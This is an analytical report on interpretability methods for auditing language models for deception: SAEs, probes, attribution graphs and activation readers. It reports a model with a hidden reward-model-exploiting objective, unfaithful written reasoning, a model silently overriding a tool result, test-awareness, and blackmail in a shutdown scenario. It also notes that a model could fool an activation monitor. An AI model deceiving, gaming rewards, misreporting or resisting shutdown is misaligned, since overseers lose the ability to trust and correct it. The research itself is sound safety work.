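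Choosing training data seems to be the use most likely to help a developer with no interest in safety. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, tested it with the public SAE for Gemma 3 12B. They scored each feature by multiplying its average activation on a dataset by the length of its decoder direction, then dividing by a measure of how irregular its strength was when active. They then fine-tuned two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, on the 100 training examples that most strongly expressed the top few features.

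On Qwen, the method had a combined score of 20.5, compared with 18.6 for training on 100 random examples and 18.9 for training on the whole dataset. Two existing methods that need no SAE scored higher. One favors examples to which the model already assigns high probability (22.6), and the other tracks how a smaller model learns each example (21.7). On Llama, the SAE method came first, but no method won even 1% of the comparisons used to judge the model's answers, so the ranking means little. The same four features ranked highest for both datasets, which makes it doubtful that the method found what was distinctive about either.

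Swift and Psounis ran all their experiments on one server with two graphics cards, and they could use an SAE built for a different model from the one they were training. Once an SAE is public, a small team can use it to work on other models at almost no extra cost. Releasing SAEs publicly therefore contributes more to spillover into deception detection than any single audit does.

Steering a model towards better reasoning has a weaker record. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that SAE features were 15% better on average than ordinary steering directions at making a model adopt a chosen reasoning strategy, but a model can adopt a strategy and still get the wrong answer. In a small experiment in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), turning up three supposed reasoning features in Gemma 3 12B never improved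 accuracy. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the model scored 26.7% without steering. One feature left that score unchanged, and the other two reduced it to 20.0% and 10.0%. All three lowered the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) found that steering raised accuracy on mathematics problems, both with SAE features and with a direction obtained by averaging differences between activations. The averaged direction worked partly by making the model use the word "First", which a prompt could also do. Putting eight worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy much more than any form of steering.

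### Where a linear probe does as well

The strongest evidence against SAEs concerns classification, which is also what a lie detector does. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks and trained probes on SAE features and on raw activations. They tested whether adding SAE probes helps someone who already picks the best of five standard kinds of classifier based on held-out examples.

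With plenty of data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then tried conditions in which they expected SAEs to help, such as very few examples or many wrong labels, and found no average gain. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, ordinary logistic regression often did better. In a forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say that they had wanted SAEs to do better, but promising results kept disappearing when they looked for a stronger baseline.

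Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025, using a task more relevant to safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests and tested them on jailbreaks they had not seen. Linear probes were nearly perfect. No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks, and further training of the SAE on chats closed only half the gap.

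A linear probe that the team trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations also did worse. The SAE seems to have lost some of the information that mattered, as the toy SAE lost the 0.3. After these and other negative results, the team deprioritized SAE research and suggested that the field had invested too much in it.

A linear probe is therefore a sensible starting point for anyone who has labelled examples of a model lying, and if a probe is enough for the audit, there is little reason to pay for SAEs. Developers who want to sort training data by topic or detect abusive messages can also use a probe. The Qwen Team's toxicity classifier scored above 0.90 on a standard accuracy measure (F1) for English using a few SAE features and little labelled data, but the team did not compare it with a probe, so the result doesn't show that SAEs are needed for this task.

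### What SAEs are still for

The usual defence of SAEs is that classification is the wrong test. A probe can detect only what its maker has examples of. Barez and colleagues recommend probes and other supervised methods when the target is known, and describe SAEs as tools for exploring which features exist. Someone looking for a hidden objective doesn't know the target at the start, so the omelette experiment in Anthropic's audit is better evidence for SAEs than any of the 113 tasks is against them.

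Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues largely agree. They expect SAEs to remain useful for investigating puzzling behaviour and mention audits as a possible use. In their own project, SAE features revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as ending with brackets, so a classifier could have learned to detect the formatting instead of the harm. They cleaned the data before comparing the methods, so the linear probes benefited from the SAE too. But they think the SAE mainly saved them time, and that they could eventually have found the problem without one. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results on dataset problems with simpler techniques.

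Some of the faults may also be fixable. One is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature covers them. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with "s" that doesn't activate on "short" because "short" has its own feature. A feature for lying could miss a particular kind of lie in the same way. The DeepMind team cites Matryoshka SAEs, a modest change to the training loss that has substantially reduced absorption, as a sign that progress is possible. The team has also continued to release SAEs. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it repeats that it has given fundamental SAE research a lower priority, but hopes the new set will be useful to others.

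### Reading neurons directly

Cammarata raises a more radical doubt about whether models need SAEs at all. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most individual neurons, the units a network itself computes with, make sense as they are. He works at Goodfire, which has trained its own SAEs.

The case for SAEs rests largely on superposition, the hypothesis that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. A well-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks he and others misread the evidence, much of which came from the image model InceptionV1. He returned to that model and found that architectural improvements made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, without a larger model or different data. When he reduced the network's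 capacity, its neurons represented broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than unrelated ones.

He reports something similar for language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes much of the apparent muddle to neurons that begin responding to additional, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

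Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on how one counts weak activations and what one accepts as a single job. The second choice leaves a lot to the interpreter, who can find a plausible connection between many pairs of topics. Paulo and colleagues offer some evidence against the hypothesis. Their automatic labels predicted SAE features much better than neurons, even when they considered only the most active neurons. But they tested smaller models from 2024, and Cammarata blames weak tools for part of the earlier failure. A fairer comparison would use the same pipeline to label and score neurons and SAE features from a current model. Even if the neurons did well, an auditor would still have to check whether any of them, alone or together, track deception.

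If Cammarata is right, auditors could skip training SAEs, the most expensive step, and go straight to labelling. Audits would depend much less on SAEs, and less of the audits' spillover would come from SAEs. But the labels would be as general as before, and a developer could use a labelled neuron to choose training data or suppress a fault, just as the Qwen Team used features.

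## Attribution graphs

A feature label, whether for an SAE feature or a single neuron, describes a concept present in a model's activations, but it doesn't show what activated the feature or what effect the feature then had. An attribution graph shows those causes and effects for one prompt. Anthropic set out the current method in two companion papers in 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al.) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al.) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

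### Building a graph

Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process the information at each position. Researchers start by replacing the feed-forward layers with transcoders. A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it can take a feed-forward layer's place because it predicts the layer's output from the layer's input instead of copying its own input.

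Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and write to every later one. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Per-layer transcoders are simpler but produce longer chains of features, averaging 3.7 steps from input to output, compared with 2.3 for cross-layer transcoders.

The substitute only approximates the original model. For a small 18-layer model, it predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. Researchers therefore correct it separately for each prompt they study. They add the difference between each real layer's output and the transcoder's output back in as an error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from earlier ones, and the factors that rescale activations, at the values the original model computed. The substitute then matches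 the original exactly on that prompt, and each feature's input, before its threshold, is a sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and the prompt's own tokens.

Each contribution is an edge in the graph. For per-layer transcoders, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* as a product:

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ × (*d*ₛᵀ *J* *e*ₜ)

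Here *a*ₛ is the source's activation, *d*ₛ is the direction it writes, *e*ₜ is the direction the target reads, and *J* is a matrix of weights that describes how the frozen parts of the model carry a signal from the source to the target. With cross-layer transcoders, researchers sum this expression over all the layers that the source writes to before the target.

Suppose the prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", an example from Lindsey and colleagues, and take invented numbers. A "Dallas" feature has activation 2 and writes the direction (0.6, 0.8). A "Texas" feature reads the direction (1, 0.5), and the frozen attention passes on half of the signal. The edge is

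2 × 0.5 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1.0

If "Dallas" adds 1 to the "Texas" feature's input and everything else adds 0.4, the total is 1.4. This is above the feature's threshold of 1, so the feature is active. Without "Dallas", it would receive only 0.4 and stay off. Researchers can test this prediction.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune it. They take the absolute strength of each edge, scale the strengths of the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, and put the results in a matrix *A*. The sum *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … then gives each node's influence on every other node along paths of any length. Keeping only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output usually cuts the number of nodes tenfold but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

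People then group features that play the same role on the prompt. For example, three features might respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but they can be grouped if the model is completing an acronym, because then only the initial D matters. Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could do all the grouping they needed. *ADAG* (2026) and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) have since automated both grouping and labelling, though the second method ignores where features occur and how they influence each other.

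The last step is to intervene on the real model, because the substitute may reach the same answer in a different way. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the features for saying a capital barely changed. When they replaced "Texas" with "California", the model answered "Sacramento". Across many pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence the graph predicted and the effect of switching the first feature off. The predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention but much worse many layers later, so longer chains deserve less trust.

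### What a graph leaves out

Freezing attention simplifies the arithmetic, but the graph can then show only what information moved, not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They found many cases in which this gap made graphs "essentially useless". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method for explaining attention patterns through features and adding those explanations to the graphs.

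Reconstruction error leaves another gap. Error terms affect later features, but they have no labels or incoming edges, so tracing stops when it reaches them. In one attempted jailbreak, a user used scrambled spelling to ask for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace what had activated the model's refusal features. This is a serious weakness for audits, since strange inputs are often the ones an auditor most wants to understand.

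Graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's absence can cause a behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features for being unable to answer, which are on by default but are suppressed by familiar names. To explain why the model invents an answer, researchers have to add these features to the graph by hand and find out what turned them off.

Each graph covers a single prompt. Researchers can calculate connections that hold across prompts, but many of the strongest are between features that are never active together, so those connections have no effect in practice.

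Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This rough judgement predates the work on attention, and the examples they published are among the successes. They say that when a graph works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours.

### The record in audits of deception

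An auditor needs a suspicious output before they can use an attribution graph to explain it. In the published cases from 2025 and 2026, researchers had either noticed the behaviour by other means or created it themselves.

Lindsey and colleagues studied the model that Anthropic had trained to please reward models, and they knew its goal from the start. The main reward-model feature was active in every chat, but when they removed the chat formatting from 100 short messages, it was active on only one. The graphs connected this and related features to specific behaviours. For example, the model often followed a poem with a verse about having written it. Suppressing the features reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

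The attribution graphs corroborated the diagnosis, and one also added to it. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the influence came from general recipe features, and the reward-model features contributed only weakly. Training had apparently produced a habit as well as a motive, so removing the motive might not stop all of the chocolate recommendations. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that auditors could find a model's ingrained traits by looking for other features tied to the chat format. This could lead to discoveries, but in this case the researchers already knew which trait to expect.

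The researchers also examined misleading written reasoning by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of a large number, which it could not calculate, and telling it that a person had got 4 as the final answer. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, as if it had calculated it. The graph showed that the 0.8 came from the suggested 4 and the next step in the problem, multiplying by 5. The researchers had built the example and already suspected this result, so the graph confirmed it. They could also change the suggested answer and see whether the model's working changed to match, a test that needs no access to the model's internals.

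The case closest to a real audit involves Claude Opus 4.6. In the model's system card, Anthropic lists attribution graphs among the interpretability methods it tried during the alignment assessment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one investigation from that audit. Automated behavioural tests had shown that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 instead of the correct sum, 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. A natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. An attribution graph supported this explanation. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and its final answer drew more on them than on the tool's result. The graph corroborated a cause that the autoencoder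 had already proposed for a problem found by behavioural tests.

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, relied on graphs more heavily. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. Starting from words such as "hidden" and "private", they followed edges through the graphs and collected 112 features that could change whether the model revealed the secret. Suppressing the ten most common features made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Amplifying them worked less well, making the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also reveal the word in half of the cases where it had withheld it. The researchers did find these features using the graphs, but they had requested the secrecy themselves, and a model that keeps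 a word secret when told to is a poor substitute for one with its own reasons to deceive.

In all of these cases, the graph explained a behaviour researchers already knew about. Automation might change that. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses graphs of individual reasoning sentences to detect written reasoning that does not reflect the model's computation, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* includes a proof of concept for searching many graphs without a particular target. Lindsey and colleagues warn against overstating the method's readiness for safety audits. They say that finding no problems would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe, because the graphs could easily miss them.

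### Open tools and their other users

Two months after the original papers, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for making attribution graphs of open models. The library calculates a graph, displays it in a browser and lets the user test the graph by changing features. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the work in collaboration with Decode Research. Neuronpedia, a site that hosts the graph viewer, reports that several other groups have reimplemented the method.

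*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that once a model has transcoders, producing a graph takes from a few seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Training the transcoders is harder. Lim and colleagues could not train their own and used a public set, which limited them to one model. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, should make this easier. Its funders include a German government ministry and organisations that support AI safety, such as Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so safety funding is helping to pay for a general-purpose tool.

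Researchers may not need transcoders, since *ADAG* builds its graphs from ordinary neurons. This would fit Cammarata's view that most neurons make sense as they are. But Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons much less interpretable than transcoder features, even when they kept only the strongest activations.

Lim and colleagues used *circuit-tracer* to study secrecy, and *CodeCircuit* (2026) used it to predict whether code written by a language model is correct. *DifFRACT* (2026) extended the general method to image generators. Each of its graphs explains a single feature at one step of image generation, not the whole image.

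### Whether graphs have improved a model

No one appears to have published a case in which an attribution graph led to a better trained model. AI companies may have unpublished examples, but the public evidence consists of explanations, error detectors and a few corrections to individual answers.

Attribution graphs explain some computations in detail. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features computes the last digit, 5, while another approximates the size of the sum, and together they give 95. When the model writes a rhyming couplet, features for a possible final word such as "rabbit" can become active before the second line begins, though Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. A developer could use such findings to look for faults, but the findings do not show how to train a model that adds or plans better.

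*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta, 2025) came closer to practical debugging. The researchers built a graph for each step of Llama 3.1 8B's written reasoning, summarised it with statistics such as the number of active features, and trained a classifier to recognise mistakes from those statistics. On arithmetic, the classifier scored 92.5 on a ranking measure where 50 is chance, compared with 76.5 for the best method that did not use graphs. Linear probes scored only about 54, so the more complex tool did help on this task. Its lead was smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it scored 70.2 against 62.6. A classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on GSM8K than the best simple method.

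The graphs also helped Zhao and colleagues correct an error. While solving 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model multiplied by 7 too early. They found an unusually active multiplication feature and set it to zero, and the model then gave the right answer. They fixed another mistake by increasing a feature's activation. Each correction applied only while the model was producing that answer and left its weights unchanged. They describe the method as too computationally intensive to be a practical checker. *CodeCircuit* has a similar limitation, since it skips prompts longer than 550 characters.

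*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) may be more useful to developers because it builds graphs of the differences between a base model and a version trained to reason, which could show them what the extra training changed. They would still need a further experiment to turn that diagnosis into a better training method.

*RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest improvement from studying a model's internal circuits, though it did not use attribution graphs. It searched for small groups of units in the feed-forward layers whose removal corrected a model's mistakes, then retrained only those units' weights. It found the units by learning which ones to switch off, first from corrected answers and then by reinforcement learning. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 80% to 91%, and across the repair experiments the models kept an average of 99.4% of their performance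 on other benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning came within three percentage points of *RESCUE*'s accuracy on GSM8K, so most of the gain did not depend on finding the circuit.

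## Models that describe activations in words

An attribution graph helps only an auditor who already has a suspicious output and can interpret a diagram of features. Activation readers, which researchers have been developing since at least 2024, turn activations directly into words. Anthropic now uses them in its audits of new models. Researchers build them with ordinary text, so they are as general as SAEs and can describe a poem or a faulty program as readily as a lie.

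### From an activation to text and back

Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and then rebuilds it. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), an NLA uses ordinary English in place of the SAE's learned dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make both halves of an NLA from copies of the model they want to interpret. The activation verbaliser receives an activation *h* in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description, *z*. The activation reconstructor then uses *z* to produce an estimate of *h*. The reconstructor needs only the model's layers up to the one where the researchers recorded *h*, so they remove the rest.

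Training makes the reconstruction error small on average:

loss = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

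Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

Plain copies of the model train badly. The verbaliser writes nonsense at first because it has not been trained to take a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore use a warm start, in which they give Claude Opus 4.5 truncated passages, ask what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each one stops, and train both halves on its answers. This brings the FVE to about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8 for the NLAs they evaluated on three Claude models.

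The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-started verbaliser helps prevent this. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowers the FVE only slightly, so they don't seem to contain a private code. The warm start also affects the style. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, points out that the descriptions sound like an inner monologue partly because the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to imagine one.

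The descriptions capture some information that affects the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

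NLAs also produce false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Broad claims about a passage's theme are right more often than specific ones, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable than isolated ones. More training did not lower the rate of false claims. Researchers can check claims about a passage against its text, but they have no such check for claims about the model's reasoning.

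The FVE does not solve this problem, because a description can score well overall while containing a false sentence. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that developers validate released NLAs by the same quantity that training optimises. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

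Another limitation is the compute that NLAs require. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 graphics processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. A trained NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so applying it to every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. *NLA Verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B*, a forum post, applied a public NLA to models with hidden behaviours and had to use only a selection of tokens for this reason.

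### Two cheaper readers

An activation oracle answers questions about activations instead of describing them freely. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the target model on about a million examples. These were questions about an assistant's instructions, yes-or-no questions such as whether a text is positive, and requests for the words before or after the activation. Training took 90 GPU-hours for Llama 3.3 70B.

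The oracles were tested on models trained to keep secrets. One set of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On another task, in which a model followed hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier interpretability method scored 52%. But a black-box method did better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks. The oracles were not trained on activations from fine-tuned models, so these results suggest that an auditor can reuse one oracle on later versions of a model.

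The drawback is that a question can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction, and that the oracles sometimes produced confident explanations that were made up. The researchers had used a minimal training recipe, which probably made both problems worse. They prefer NLAs when an auditor has only a vague idea of what is wrong.

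The Jacobian lens needs no second language model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the fact that a small change to an activation *h* in one layer also changes the activations in the final layer. A table of numbers called a Jacobian records how strongly. They average these tables over many positions in 1,000 passages to get one matrix, *J*, for each layer, and then calculate

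lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* *h*))

A model normally uses the functions norm and softmax and the matrix *W* to turn its final activation into a probability for each token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later.

This takes much less compute than training an SAE or an NLA, but the output is only a ranked list of tokens. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear together, the reader has to guess how the model relates them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

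### The hidden-objective audit without the training data

In the earlier rounds of Anthropic's auditing game, successful auditors relied on the documents that had taught the model about reward-model biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an agent could succeed without those documents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know the paper about the game. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text and varied which tools and data the agent received. An agent succeeded if it established that the model knew it was exploiting documented reward-model biases.

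Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a research summary, gives the win rates for agents without access to training data. The table also compares the tools for agents that could search some or all of that data.

| Training data the agent could search | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 12–15% of runs won with an NLA; under 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools |
| Pretraining text, including the invented documents | Text search did well by itself, and an NLA added nothing |
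| All training data | Agents did worse than with the pretraining text alone, but an NLA raised their win rate |

The SAE did not reliably help in any condition. Agents did worse with more data because they expected the fault to come from later stages of training and mostly searched there. With only the pretraining text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Dubach therefore thinks the headline comparison overstates the NLA's advantage. Anthropic replies in effect that real audits may be harder than this game, since the data behind a bad motive could be very rare, or no specific data might be responsible.

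In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the response, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known reward-model biases. The NLA helped substantially, even though its own training text did not include the incriminating documents. It helped agents connect the odd behaviours to their cause, but not find more of them.

This result calls for caution because the researchers made the NLA from the audited model, whose weights already contained knowledge of the invented documents. The NLA's descriptions may therefore draw on that knowledge as well as on the activations. The source might not matter to an auditor, but it affects whether the NLA would reveal a motive that no document describes. Running the same NLA on activations from an unmodified Haiku 3.5 would help separate the two sources.

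The choice of layer also helped. Earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the model's midpoint, so the researchers trained the NLA there. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth the researchers used in their other evaluations, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who did not know the answer would have had to try several layers, training a new NLA for each one.

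The Jacobian lens might provide some of the same information with fewer resources. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to this model at the start of its responses and found "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 tokens, even on questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a version without the hidden objective. But they knew which words to look for, and an auditor who didn't would have had to notice them among more ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant".

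### Tests that the model recognises

A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated this with a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then used the Jacobian lens to remove the directions for words such as "fake" and "simulation" from its activations. The share of runs in which it said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 runs. It still did not attempt blackmail in the great majority of runs, so suspicion was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

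To look for unstated suspicions of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to 50 random tokens from each Opus 4.6 transcript and counted the transcript if any of the descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the model was aware of being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure was 16% on a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, where it never voiced a suspicion, and under 1% in real conversations with users.

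Nobody can check these figures against what the model represented. An indirect test is to vary how much the situation resembles an evaluation. Rewriting prompts from 11 evaluations to be more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged, and steering the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test changed it in the expected direction.

The absolute rates are much less trustworthy. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than Opus 4.6 stated it openly. Yet in the model's system card, Anthropic reported very high rates of awareness from a similar reader on blackmail transcripts, often where the model did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

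These measurements mainly help safety researchers judge their own tests. They may also help a developer interpret capability scores, because the descriptions sometimes identify SWE-bench by name. But knowing that a model recognises a benchmark doesn't make the model better at coding.

### Why Claude answered in Russian

The audit of Opus 4.6 also shows how searching for hidden reasoning can improve a product. Early versions of the model sometimes replied in another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one case, the model answered in Russian after a user wrote that it was 3 a.m., that they were drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and that they felt like dying.

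According to the system card, an activation reader's description mentioned Russian at the word "next", well before "vodka". An SAE feature for Russia became active at the same word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They also examined cases involving Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In all five transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

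The model seemed to be inferring the user's native language from very slight cues. The researchers suspected that the cause was faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. A model trained on such examples would learn to guess the original language and answer in it. The researchers then found examples like this in the training data. Retraining the model without them would test the explanation more directly, but the data did match a fairly specific prediction.

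Safety is one reason to fix this fault, since a person in distress received a reply they might not have been able to read, and the model acted on an unstated assumption about the user. But any company selling a chatbot would want to fix it even without the safety concern. The Qwen Team used SAE features to reduce the same kind of error as part of ordinary model development.

The repair is harder to call a capability gain. The model could already write English, and better data would not teach it to reason or solve new problems. But spillover also includes making models cheaper to build, and the NLA may have saved engineers some time. The fix is best described as an improvement in product quality with a small capability component. Even that component is not entirely due to the NLA, since testers would have noticed replies in Russian without it. The NLA's main contribution was to raise the suspicion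 of mismatched languages, which a simple program could then have searched for.

Another case in the system card bears more directly on capability. On a geometry problem, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out the correct area, 24, but wrote 48, which training had rewarded because the answer key was wrong. An attribution graph traced the answer to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem, and an activation reader described 48 as the standard answer. Correcting answer keys should improve a model's mathematics, whatever the reason for checking them. Anthropic investigated this case out of concern for the model's welfare, because its written reasoning looked distressed. The case is therefore evidence of spillover from activation readers, but not from deception audits in particular.

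SAEs have produced a similar case with a measured capability gain. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* applied them to training runs for the strategy game Diplomacy, partly to detect unsafe or unintended behaviour, and also found language switching. According to their forum post on the study, the researchers improved an untrained agent's performance by 14.2% by adding the features they had discovered to its instructions. The gain was measured in only one game and came from a change to the prompt.

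The Jacobian lens has also led to a new training method. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. In later tests without interruptions, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on tasks where an agent had invented a software bug. Removing the directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, so the training seems to have worked largely through them. They call the method a general-purpose technique for shaping a model's internal thoughts, but their tests concerned honesty and don't show whether it also improves planning or mathematics.

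Other uses in training could make the readers less useful for audits. Dubach warns against rewarding a model based on what an NLA writes about its activations. The model could learn to produce activations that the NLA describes in harmless terms while still pursuing whatever else training rewards.

### Readers built from the model they read

NLAs and activation oracles begin as copies of the target model, so audits may benefit from progress in capabilities. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, give the clearest evidence. They leave the model unchanged and train only a small adapter that rescales an activation and adds a fixed list of numbers before inserting it into a prompt:

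*f*(*h*) = α*h* + *b*

For Llama 3.1 8B, the adapter has only 4,097 trainable parameters, so most of the ability to interpret activations must come from the model itself. In Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, this ability improved with size, and it improved faster than the models' ability to describe the same topics when given their names in an ordinary prompt.

Results for NLAs are harder to interpret. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three Claude NLAs but did best on four of five tests of whether descriptions contained known information. The researchers trained the three with different budgets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a better model.

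A reader may not need to be as capable as its target, or even be built from the same model. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a reader based on Qwen3 4B interpreted the activations of larger target models better than readers built from those models did. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) proposes a framework for explaining activations across models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model reads its own activations best simply because it already uses the same internal representation, while a different model must first learn to translate it. If better training can teach other models to translate, auditors will depend less on having a copy of the most capable model.

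Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can also be reused on fine-tuned models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied NLAs without retraining to lightly fine-tuned versions of the original models. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. An NLA's descriptions of the difference between a secret-keeping model's activations and the original model's revealed the secret word for most of the models tested.

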